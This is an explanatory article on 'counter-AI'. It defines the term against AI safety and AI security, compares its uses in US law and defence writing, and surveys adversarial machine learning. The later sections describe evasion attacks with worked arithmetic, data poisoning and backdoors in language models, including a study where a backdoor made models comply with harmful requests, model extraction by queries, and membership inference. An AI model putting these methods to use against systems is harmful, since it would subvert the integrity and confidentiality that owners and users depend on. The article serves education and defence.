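# Counter-AI: what the term means and how it differs from AI safety

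## How can an AI system fail, and when is the failure an attack?

Counter-AI is a national-security term for techniques that defeat or subvert an artificial intelligence (AI) system. An army might use them against an opponent's surveillance software and will want to protect its own software from them. Counter-AI borders on two larger fields, AI security and AI safety. AI security protects AI systems from people who deliberately attack, manipulate or steal them. AI safety aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether or not anyone attacks them. All three deal with systems that go wrong, and an accident can look the same as an attack from the outside. Telling them apart requires some understanding of how these systems come to work as they do.

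### Models, training and use

The central part of a modern AI system is a model, a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as a label. The system is the model plus everything around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, makes this distinction. It matters here because an attacker can target either the model or the system.

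Suppose an army hangs cameras over a road and wants software that tells military trucks from civilian vehicles. In ordinary software, a programmer would write the rules (more than six wheels, a canvas roof, a certain shade of green), and a colleague could read them and object to one. Engineers now mostly use deep learning instead, in which the model learns from examples. They collect many thousands of photographs of vehicles, and people label each one "military" or "civilian". The model begins as a large collection of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. During training, the model repeatedly takes in a photograph and outputs a label. A formula called the loss function scores how wrong the label was, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the score. In an image model, as Bengio and colleagues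 describe it, the first layers may come to respond to edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into whole objects. The model learns these features through training, without anyone specifying them.

After training, once the cameras go up, the model applies its finished weights to new pictures, a step that researchers call inference. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks partly by whether they happen during training or after deployment. Data gathered in use can later become training data, and *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes a system whose developers keep retraining the model this way. If the army does this, whoever controls what drives past the cameras this year has some influence over what next year's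 model learns.

The finished model is a file of numbers, so an inspector cannot find a line in it stating that a canvas roof means a military truck. Any single weight may contribute to the label of every vehicle. Researchers can partly work out what happens inside a model, but confidence in it still depends heavily on testing. Engineers run the model on photographs that it did not encounter in training and count the errors. Such a test covers only the situations that the testers thought to include. Defences have the same weakness. Modern cryptographic methods often come with a formal proof that they are secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Engineers therefore tend to adopt a defence because it appears to work, and a new attack may defeat it.

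### Accidents and deliberate acts

Well before deep learning came into wide use, engineers divided failures into accidents, which safety engineering dealt with, and deliberate acts, which security engineering dealt with. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) traces this division through the technical standards for cars, factories and computer networks. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which hides the difference. The international guide on safety standards defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The standard on information security aims to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Zhao also cites a rule of thumb from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns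 the harm its surroundings may do to the system.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses an analogy to show why accidental failures and attacks need different tools. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, with a checksum, a short number computed from the message, to catch errors. Suppose the message is the digits 3, 1, 4 and the checksum is their sum, 8. If noise turns the 4 into a 9, Bob gets a sum of 13, compares it with the 8 Alice sent, and detects the error. But if an attacker, Eve, changes the 4 to a 9, she can also replace the 8 with 13. Bob's check then passes, even though the message is damaged in the same way. The checksum works well against noise but is close to useless against Eve, because she can adapt to it. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold, so that Eve cannot compute a matching value for her altered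 message.

The two professions therefore work differently. Safety engineers list hazards, estimate how often parts fail and add measures until the remaining risk is tolerable. Security engineers list what is worth protecting and who might want it, then look for the routes an intruder could take and try to block them. *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)* (Paul, 2015) notes that safety engineering traditionally left out malevolent behaviour, and names the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as the events that changed this. Some engineers now prefer a single definition covering both safety and security, as Leveson (2020) proposes, but most writing on AI still separates the two.

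A single incident can also involve both safety and security. Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose maker has shown that the car can handle every hazardous situation on its list. An attacker bypasses the check on software updates and installs an update that changes a threshold in the car's perception software. The intrusion is a security failure, but it also invalidates the maker's argument that the car is safe.

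### Failures without an enemy

The army trained its vehicle camera on photographs from a dry summer. In November, fog blurs the outlines of the trucks, and the model starts labelling military trucks as civilian. No component has broken and no one has interfered. Bengio and colleagues call this an out-of-distribution failure, meaning that the model stops working properly in conditions its training didn't cover. The car industry has a separate standard for such hazards, which Zhao explains come from the limits of a function that is working as built. The remedies are ordinary safety engineering. The army can add foggy photographs to the training set, pass any low-confidence picture to a human, or take the camera out of use below a certain visibility. Weather records will give a fair estimate of how many days a year the problem will occur.

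A badly chosen training goal produces a failure that no change of weather will cure. Suppose that of every 1,000 vehicles on the road, 990 are civilian and 10 are military, and that the engineers tell the training process to make as few errors as possible. Consider two models it might arrive at. Model A labels everything "civilian". It makes 10 errors in 1,000, which is 99 per cent accuracy, and never finds a truck. Model B finds 9 of the 10 trucks but also raises 30 false alarms, so it makes 31 errors. By the goal the engineers set, A is the better model. The army obviously wanted B. The repair is to make a missed truck cost more than a false alarm:

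loss = (c × missed trucks + false alarms) ÷ all vehicles

With c = 1, the losses are 0.010 for A and 0.031 for B. With c = 20, they are 0.20 and 0.05. B has the lower loss whenever c is above about 3.3. Someone has to set c by deciding how bad a missed truck is, because no number of photographs can determine it.

The general term for this is goal misspecification, which means that the objective developers write down imperfectly represents the one they have in mind. In a related failure, goal misgeneralisation, the objective is fine but the model still learns the wrong thing. For example, if every military truck in the training photographs stood on mud, a model could score very well by detecting mud.

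Both problems belong to alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. Alignment matters more for systems that plan and act than for a camera that sorts trucks, because a wrong aim can lead to a long series of wrong actions instead of one wrong label. Usage of the term "misalignment" varies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for systems that match highly skilled people across most non-physical work. It reserves "misalignment" for cases in which a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and it defines "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that the model learned in training. It classes harm that a system causes without such knowledge as a mistake, which is the case with the camera in the fog.

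### Failures with an enemy

Now the opposing army learns about the cameras. Its soldiers bolt patterned panels to their trucks, and the model labels the trucks "civilian". The output is the same as it was in the fog, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from a log of the camera's labels. This failure is an attack because somebody chose the input for the error it produces. Researchers call this type of attack evasion. A repair may not last, because soldiers can repaint their trucks when the old pattern stops working, whereas fog doesn't change in response to better training photographs. Among well-known real cases, Vassilev and colleagues list altered images that led vision models to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

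Security specialists describe an attack by which of the three properties it damages.

- **Confidentiality** means that secrets stay secret. A medical model that can be made to reveal the patient records in its training data has lost it. Vassilev and colleagues file such cases under "privacy", the more common word in research on attacks against machine learning.
- **Integrity** means that nobody has altered or misled the system. The stop sign that a model labels as a speed limit is a breach of integrity, and so is the disguised truck.
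- **Availability** means that the system keeps working for the people who need it. An attacker can damage it by sending a chatbot inputs that take so much computation to process that other users wait or get nothing.

A system can be judged secure only against a specified attacker. A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can access. For the roadside camera, the attacker might be the opposing army, which wants to move trucks past the camera without a "military" label. Its soldiers can change the look of their own vehicles, but they cannot reach the camera, the training photographs or the weights, and they know little beyond the fact that the camera exists. Each of these assumptions limits what a successful test proves. A camera that withstands painted trucks may still fail if someone bribes a clerk to mislabel a few hundred training photographs,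 because the threat model did not include the clerk.

Attacks are also classified by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of them, and grey-box attacks fall in between. Few real attackers start with full knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study white-box attacks anyway because these attacks test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

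Theft can move an attacker along that scale. Suppose an intruder copies the model's weights from the army's server. The camera's labels remain as accurate as before, so no accuracy test will detect the theft, but the model is no longer confidential. The opposing army can now run it on its own computers and test disguises in private until it finds one that works, so the breach of confidentiality leads to a breach of integrity. As one precaution, Shah and colleagues recommend limiting the number of people who can access a model's weights without anyone else's approval.

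AI security deals with disguise and theft. Lin and colleagues define it as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, with the aim of preserving the three properties. Kiribuchi and colleagues define it similarly. The catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues leaves out flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures with no adversary present, so it excludes the failures caused by the fog and the badly chosen goal.

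People can also use an AI system to do harm without attacking it. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm against the intent of its developer. For example, a company might sell the vehicle software to manage traffic at warehouse gates, and a militia might buy it to pick out ambulances to ambush. The model would still label every ambulance correctly. Developers try to prevent misuse by vetting customers and monitoring use, but both precautions depend on the developer controlling access, so they don't stop a thief who runs a stolen copy on a private computer.

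## What does "counter-AI" mean, and who uses the word?

In US law, "counter-AI" means a kind of attack. Soldiers, former intelligence officers and companies have also used the word for defence against such attacks, for a form of warfare, and for ways of stopping hackers who use AI. The legal definition is the most precise, so it is a good standard to compare the others against.

### The definition in US law

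Section 6504 of the US Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center*, requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, to set up an Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The section first defines "counter-artificial intelligence" by listing two things a person might do to an AI system and the purpose they must serve to meet the definition.

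The definition includes attempts to "extract information about the behavior or characteristics" of the system. The opposing army could do this by driving trucks of different colours past the roadside camera and noting which ones bring out a patrol, or by stealing the model's weights and examining them.

The other is "to learn how to manipulate" a system, as soldiers do when they test patterned panels in a workshop until they find one that changes the label the system assigns. Read strictly, the words cover learning to manipulate the system but not manipulating it, so driving a truck fitted with the panel down the road would not count as counter-AI. Congress is very unlikely to have wanted that, because guidance that covered preparing for an attack but not the attack itself would be of little use.

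These activities count as counter-AI only when someone does them "in order to subvert the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a system, the three properties that security protects. A student who sends a chatbot thousands of questions to study its political opinions is extracting information about its behaviour, but isn't practising counter-AI because the student isn't trying to subvert anything. The same clause rules out accidents, such as fog that makes the camera fail, because nobody intends them.

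The attacker's final target may be the AI system or an "adjacent system". Suppose the army connects its camera to a barrier that lifts for any vehicle with a "civilian" label. The barrier contains no AI, yet soldiers who study the camera in order to open the barrier still fall under the definition. Including adjacent systems matters more as companies connect AI models to email, files and payments, because an attacker may target a model only to reach those systems. The law does not define "adjacent", so if a payroll computer shares a network with the barrier, it is unclear whether the computer is adjacent to the camera.

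Some hostile acts fall outside the definition. One is misuse, such as having a chatbot write fraudulent emails to a bank's customers. If the criminals also study the bank's AI spam filter to get past it, that part is counter-AI. Another is destroying the building that houses the camera's server with a missile. This damages availability, but the attacker doesn't need to know anything about how the model behaves.

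The definition of counter-AI is not limited to enemies of the United States, so it would also cover an American agency that probed a foreign army's targeting software to make it fail. But the tasks that section 6504 gives the NSA's centre are defensive. The centre must develop guidance to "prevent or mitigate" counter-AI techniques and promote the secure adoption of AI in national-security systems and the defence industry. In the law's terms, the centre therefore works against counter-AI. The definition applies only within section 6504, so other agencies can define the word differently, and at least one has.

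### Two bills and a second name

The definition comes word for word from an earlier Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (Warner and Tillis, 2024). Most of that bill dealt with reporting AI incidents and weaknesses, and only its last section proposed the NSA centre. Under the bill, the centre would also have run a subsidised test-bed where outside researchers could examine companies' private models with the companies' consent, and coordinated its work with the government's AI Safety Institute. Section 6504 omits both tasks and adds a clause allowing the NSA's director to close the centre after three years if the director first explains the decision to the congressional intelligence committees.

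The 2024 bill defines an AI security vulnerability as a weakness that a third party could exploit "without authorization", but its definition of counter-AI doesn't mention authorization. It is therefore unclear whether counter-AI includes red-teaming, in which a team attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The team does subvert the system during the test, but its ultimate purpose is to help the owner repair it.

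Two years later, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) repeated the definition word for word but applied it to a different term, "adversarial-artificial intelligence". The bill never uses this term after defining it. It amends section 6504, mainly to give the NSA's centre a test-bed to try out the most capable models before their release, but leaves that section's definition of counter-AI unchanged. If Congress passed the bill as drafted, federal law would have two terms with the same definition.

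Warner's bill gives no reason for the new name, "adversarial AI". It may be meant to match the term researchers use for the study of such attacks, adversarial machine learning. The bill's list of AI vulnerabilities refers to the NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues, which has that term as its title. The new name is hardly clearer than the old one, because it could just as well mean AI that belongs to an adversary.

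### Counter-AI as attack

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which does much of its research for the US military, uses the word much as the law does. In describing a webcast on the subject, SEI wrote that defending AI requires an understanding of "AI offense—that is, counter AI". In October 2024 it also published a white paper, *Counter AI: What Is It and What Can You Do About It?*, by Nathan VanHoudnos and five colleagues.

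PythiaCyber's *Is The Hottest Thing In AI Part Of Your Cybersecurity Process?* (2025), a post on a cybersecurity blog, quotes at length from a Carnegie Mellon white paper on counter-AI, apparently this one. The quoted passage divides the work into three phases, which the roadside camera can illustrate:

1. **Model the target.** The soldiers obtain access to the camera's model. If they can't, they gather enough information to build a proxy, a stand-in that is likely to have the same weaknesses.
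2. **Train the counter.** In ordinary training, engineers keep the photographs fixed while the model's weights change. The attackers do the reverse. They keep the weights fixed and change the photograph, for example by altering the pattern on a truck, until the model gives the label they want.
3. **Test the counter.** They try the pattern on several other models that they did not use in designing it, and in several settings, because the real camera will differ from the proxy.

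A "counter" in this sense is something people build, like the patterned panel. The first two phases match fairly closely the two activities in the legal definition, extracting information and learning to manipulate. The law has no equivalent of the third phase, though an attacker who skipped it would have little idea whether the panel would work on the road.

Military writers tend to use the word more broadly. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes "counter-AI warfare" as a Chinese military concept for attacking an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power. The concept includes decoys and corrupted data, which the legal definition could also cover, as well as physical strikes on data centres, which it leaves out. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that Australia should specialise in "hybrid counter-AI"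 while the superpowers compete in AI itself. It proposes two methods, called Data Deserts and Inverse Logic, meant to exploit AI's dependence on data and on predictable behaviour. In both cases the aim is to take away the advantage an enemy gains from AI, and manipulating a model is only one way to do so.

### Counter-AI as protection

Other people use "counter-AI" for the opposite activity, protecting AI systems from attack. In The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, a former official who led digital transformation at the CIA describes a "silent race to protect AI systems from manipulation" and calls counter-AI a shield. In one of the essay's examples, an insider at a bank alters old lending data so that a model trained on it rejects good applicants from certain neighbourhoods. In another, an enemy puts a pattern on its vehicles that makes a drone classify them as civilian infrastructure.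 Under section 6504 the insider and the enemy are practising counter-AI, whereas the essay uses the term for the effort to stop them. The "offensive capabilities" the essay calls for are red teams that test AI systems by attacking them as an enemy would.

The US Army has used the word in a similar way. In August 2024 its acquisition office announced an initiative called #CounterAI. Breaking Defense's *Break and counter* (2024) reported that Jennifer Swanson, a deputy assistant secretary of the Army, said the aim was to keep the Army's own platforms and algorithms secure from attack. The Army already had another defensive initiative, #DefendAI, which dealt with problems that might come with algorithms bought from outside suppliers. Swanson said #CounterAI dealt more with adversaries.

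The same article opens with another description, of the Army preparing to defend itself against an enemy's use of AI. This is a different job from Swanson's, because an army could protect every algorithm it owns and still have no defense against a swarm of enemy drones that use AI to find their targets.

### Counter-AI against hackers who use AI

Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, uses "counter-AI" for a way of protecting computer networks. Sant-Miller writes in *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries* that hackers increasingly rely on AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. An agent that breaks into a network has to read what it finds there to decide what to do next, so defenders can plant false passwords, decoy servers and misleading files. Some of these traps waste the agent's time, some reveal its methods, and others lead it away from anything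 valuable until the defenders can shut it out. Booz Allen reports success with such traps in its own tests. Its *Vellox Labs Guile* page, which advertises a product built on them, calls the technique "Counter AI tradecraft".

Although this is defence, it fits the legal definition rather well, because the defenders learn how an AI system behaves and then manipulate it so that it fails. But here the AI belongs to the intruder, and the people manipulating it are protecting their own network. Read literally, section 6504 would have the NSA's centre write guidance for preventing such traps, which Congress presumably did not intend.

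A looser version of this meaning covers any defence against attacks made with AI, even if the defenders never touch the attackers' AI. This usage seems to have led to a misunderstanding. An organisation asked CSIAC, a US defence research service, about industry investment in products to support "counter-artificial intelligence offensive tools and techniques". The phrase could mean offensive tools for use against AI, or ways to counter offensive tools that use AI. Payne, Friar and Smedley (2024), in *Counter-AI Offensive Tools and Techniques*, took it in the second sense and answered that the best way to counter offensive AI tools was with defensive ones. They listed products that detect malicious software and spam, and quoted a forecast that spending on AI for cybersecurity would reach $46 billion by 2027. The organisation had also asked what "counter-AI investments" companies were making,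 which suggests that it may have wanted to know about tools for attacking AI, a different industry from the one in the forecast.

The table sets the five meanings side by side.

| Meaning | Used by | Target | Who acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking AI | US Congress; SEI | An AI system, or another system through it | Anyone who wants to subvert the target | Soldiers find a pattern that makes a camera label their truck "civilian" |
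| Warfare against an opponent's AI | Chinese military writers, as described by Defense One; The Forge | The opponent's data, algorithms and computing power | Armed forces | An army sets out decoys and bombs a data centre |
| Protecting one's own AI | The Cipher Brief; the US Army, as reported by Breaking Defense | Attacks on that AI | The AI's owner | An army checks its training photographs for false labels |
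| Trapping hackers' AI | Sant-Miller | An AI agent that has entered a network | The network's owner | A bank plants a false password that leads the agent to a decoy server |
| Stopping attacks made with AI | Payne and colleagues | The attack, whatever AI lies behind it | Security staff | A filter blocks fraudulent emails that a chatbot wrote |

### "The agency funds counter-AI"

If this sentence appeared in a newspaper, different readers would interpret it differently. A lawyer who knows section 6504 will conclude that the agency pays people to work out how to subvert AI systems. A reader of The Cipher Brief will conclude that it pays people to make its own AI harder to subvert. An officer who has studied Chinese doctrine may imagine preparations for war, including strikes on data centres. A network manager who has just bought Booz Allen's product will think of decoy servers, and someone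 who understands the word as Payne and colleagues did may think of a better spam filter.

These differences could affect decisions. Two members of a budget committee might both vote to fund counter-AI, one hoping to disable foreign drones and the other to protect hospital software. A third, who objects to offensive weapons, might vote to cut the money and so remove the protection for hospitals. The opposite sentence, "the agency works to prevent counter-AI", could also mislead. If the term is used as in section 6504, the sentence accurately describes the NSA's centre, but to a reader of The Cipher Brief it would sound as if the agency were sabotaging the country's defences.

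A single text can also use the word in more than one sense. PythiaCyber's post quotes Carnegie Mellon's three phases of attack, but then itself lists counter-AI among the measures that protect a company from deception by criminals. The two senses are easy to confuse because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. If a laboratory discovers a pattern that can fool the army's camera, the pattern can disguise enemy trucks, but the army can also use it to test and improve the camera. The laboratory's spending would therefore be hard to divide between attack and defense.

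"Counter-AI" is nevertheless best used to mean attacks on AI systems. A statute defines it that way, a major research institute uses it that way, and protection against such attacks already has a clear name, "AI security". Writers who mean something else can avoid confusion with a longer phrase, such as "protecting the Army's algorithms".

Several writers prefer "countermeasures", an established military word for things like camouflage and decoys. Slides from CSIAC (2022) describe "AI countermeasures", which share the goals of traditional ones, such as evading detection, but are designed specifically to defeat AI. Their examples include graffiti meant to fool a model. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion article, proposes polluting the data behind a language model or interfering with people's prompts to it. Articles of War's *Anti-AI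 Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), on the law of armed conflict, uses "anti-AI countermeasures", which is clearer because "AI countermeasures" could also mean countermeasures that use AI.

### From "counter-AI" to "counter SI"

The "SI" in Sant-Miller's title stands for "super intelligence" and probably comes from a change in official language. President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) on 29 September 2026. The order is meant to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that federal agencies must use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt.

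The order changes the name but not the meaning. According to Stanciuc, SI is whatever US law already defines as AI, although the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was given 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider. Dickey, a lawyer, also concludes in *AI by any other name?*, published the day after the order, that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. Section 6504 still defines "counter-artificial intelligence" because an executive order cannot amend a statute. An NSA employee writing a new report on the subject would presumably have to call it "counter-super intelligence" or "counter SI" while citing a law that uses the older term.

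The order applies only to federal agencies, but companies that sell to the government have a reason to follow its vocabulary. Booz Allen seems to have done so only in part, since Sant-Miller's text uses "counter SI" under a heading that still reads "counter AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in early December that some agencies were also still writing "AI".

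The new term is also ambiguous. Sant-Miller is writing about software that hackers already use to break into networks, but "superintelligence" typically refers, as Giella notes, to a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. A reader who knows that meaning could take "counter SI" for a plan to stop a machine more intelligent than the people who built it, which is a concern of AI safety. Anyone searching US government documents written since September 2026 will need to try both terms and check what each writer meant.

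## What does counter-AI take from adversarial machine learning?

Most counter-AI techniques come from adversarial machine learning, which studies defences as well as attacks and is older than deep learning. In 2004, researchers were already showing how to get messages past spam filters built on simple models. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted online between 2021 and July 2024.

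A Software Engineering Institute training script for newcomers (2023) sorts attacks by whether they make a system learn, do or reveal the wrong thing. The NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues sorts them first by the security property they damage, then by the stage at which they happen and what the attacker controls and knows. For generative AI, which produces text or images, the catalogue adds the aim of misuse, which means getting around limits the owner has put on a system's output.

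The institute's version is easier to remember, but an input that only slows a chatbot down doesn't fit it well. The NIST version covers that attack but lists some attacks several times. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that model poisoning (tampering with the model itself) has three separate entries. They sort their own eleven types by technique instead.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker must control | Property damaged | Learn, do or reveal |
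|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input so that a trained model gets it wrong | The input | Integrity | Do |
| Poisoning | Corrupts training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants | Some of the training data | Integrity or availability | Learn |
| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present | Some of the training data, and later the input | Usually integrity | Learn, then do |
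| Extraction | Copies a model, or recovers its training data, by querying it | Queries to the model | Confidentiality | Reveal |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that a language model reads | A prompt, or an email, file or web page | Any of the three | Do or reveal |

### Evasion

The arithmetic of evasion is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, the simplest kind of model. Suppose the army's roadside camera used one. It would turn each photograph into a list of numbers called features, x₁ to xₙ, each giving the brightness of one spot on a scale from 0 to 1. It would multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and add a constant, b:

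score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = w·x + b

A positive score means "military" and a negative one "civilian". The enemy wants to push the score below zero, but can change each feature by no more than a small amount, ε, because larger changes would be obvious. Where a weight is positive, darkening the spot lowers the score. Where it is negative, brightening the spot does. The best attack therefore shifts every feature by the full ε against the sign of its weight, and each shift lowers the score by ε times the size of that weight:

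new score = w·x + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

No other change within the limit does more damage, since every feature already contributes as much as it can.

Now suppose there are 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, ε is 0.01, and a truck scores 0.8. The sizes of the weights add up to 100, so the attack lowers the score by 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. The new score is −0.2, so the model labels the truck "civilian". An ordinary digital image has 256 levels of brightness, so a shift of 0.01 is two or three levels, which a person would hardly notice.

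Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. Suppose dirt and flicker move each feature by 0.01, up or down at random. Each change moves the score by 0.001, but most of these movements cancel out. The typical total is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03, so the score stays near 0.8. The attack is about thirty times stronger because all its small changes move the score in the same direction.

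If the weights stay the same size, the effect of the attack grows in proportion to the number of features, but the effect of noise grows only with its square root. The attack would move the score by 0.01 with 10 features and by 10 with 10,000, where noise would move it by about 0.1. This also helps explain why a model can do well in ordinary tests and still be easy to fool. Ordinary test photographs contain plenty of noise, but almost never the one combination of small changes that does the most harm.

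*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) set out this argument and extended it to deep networks. Although a deep network's score is not a simple weighted sum, someone with the weights can calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the model's loss. The paper's method shifts every pixel by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. On a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. A deeper network misclassified 89.4 per cent of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Those attacks changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, though people could still read the digits. With photographs, a far smaller change can be enough. In the example that the Software Engineering Institute uses in its teaching, an imperceptible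 pattern makes a model label a panda as a gibbon.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. The attack works, but this explanation is doubtful. If it were right, a photograph and its altered copy should lie in a single region where the network behaves linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two lie in different regions, and that the network's behaviour is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The original derivation is exact for linear classifiers but only roughly applies to deeper models. A textbook, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), makes only the narrower claim that a large number of features is a potential cause. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on patterns that predict the label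 but that people don't perceive.

An attacker without the weights can still query the model repeatedly and adjust the input according to the answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that this typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent techniques. The attacker can also design the attack on a proxy model. Such attacks often transfer to the real model, apparently because models that learn the same task draw similar boundaries between labels. Attacks on physical objects are harder because the pattern has to survive changes in distance, angle and light, but researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

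Criminals often try to evade detection without using mathematical methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to get past the detector, using simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

The best-established defence is adversarial training, which adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. It cut the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network on altered inputs from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size left the rate between 86 and 90 per cent, as expected from the arithmetic above. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually makes a model less accurate on normal inputs. Randomised smoothing takes a model's most common answer over many noisy copies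 of an input. It can provably resist alterations, but only those below a certain size.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning happens before the model is finished, and it works because training treats an attacker's examples like any others. In the crudest form, the attacker mislabels a large share of the data. This ruins the model for everyone, so the owner will probably notice the fall in accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer for only a few chosen inputs and is much harder to spot.

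A backdoor is harder still, because it usually requires control of both the training data and the later input. Suppose the enemy bribes the clerk who labels the army's photographs to add a few hundred pictures of military trucks with an orange triangle on the door, all labelled "civilian". The model learns to treat the triangle as a sign of a civilian vehicle. It still labels every other truck correctly, so an accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem. To use the backdoor, the enemy then has to paint triangles on real trucks. Safety researchers also plant backdoors, as a model of misalignment.

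Attackers can also train a model with a backdoor and post it online for others to download. The Software Engineering Institute gives the example of a traffic-sign model that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a trigger is present. Anyone who builds on the downloaded model may inherit the backdoor.

Attackers normally find it hard to get access to training data, and Vassilev and colleagues list only a few real cases of tampering with it. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. Attackers can also tamper with the training data of large language models, because developers collect text from all over the web. A published data set may be a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some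 of the domains and replace their content. Publishers can guard against this by issuing a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, so anyone who downloads it can check that it hasn't changed.

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to plant a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a project that included the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model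 produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally without it.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent, the share in an earlier study, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. One likely reason 250 documents were enough at every size is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution.

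Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

These results show that a small number of documents can plant a backdoor in a model of this size, but not that the backdoor would still work in a finished product. The study didn't test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the safety training that companies carry out before release. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a backdoor that made an AI agent act maliciously in particular circumstances might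 take more documents. Nobody has established how many the largest current models would need.

### Extraction

An enemy who can send a linear classifier any list of features and read its score can recover the whole model. A list of zeros returns the constant, b. A list with a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere returns w₁ + b, and subtracting b gives w₁. Repeating this for each of 1,000 features reveals all the weights after 1,001 queries in total, and the enemy can then work out the evasion pattern exactly.

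Deep networks are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction is impossible in general, so attackers settle for a model that performs about as well, and even finding a functionally equivalent one can take a prohibitive amount of computation. Researchers have, however, recovered one layer of weights from commercial language models by sending them queries. Owners can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, but a well-resourced attacker can get around both.

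Other attacks recover information about the training data. They work because training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a model tends to do better on those than on similar examples outside the training set. In membership inference, the attacker measures the loss on a record and guesses that it was in the training set if the loss is below a threshold. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, a correct guess reveals a diagnosis. Property inference estimates facts about the data as a whole. An enemy who learned that hardly any of the army's photographs show snow could move its trucks when there is snow on the ground, because the model would probably miss more of them then.

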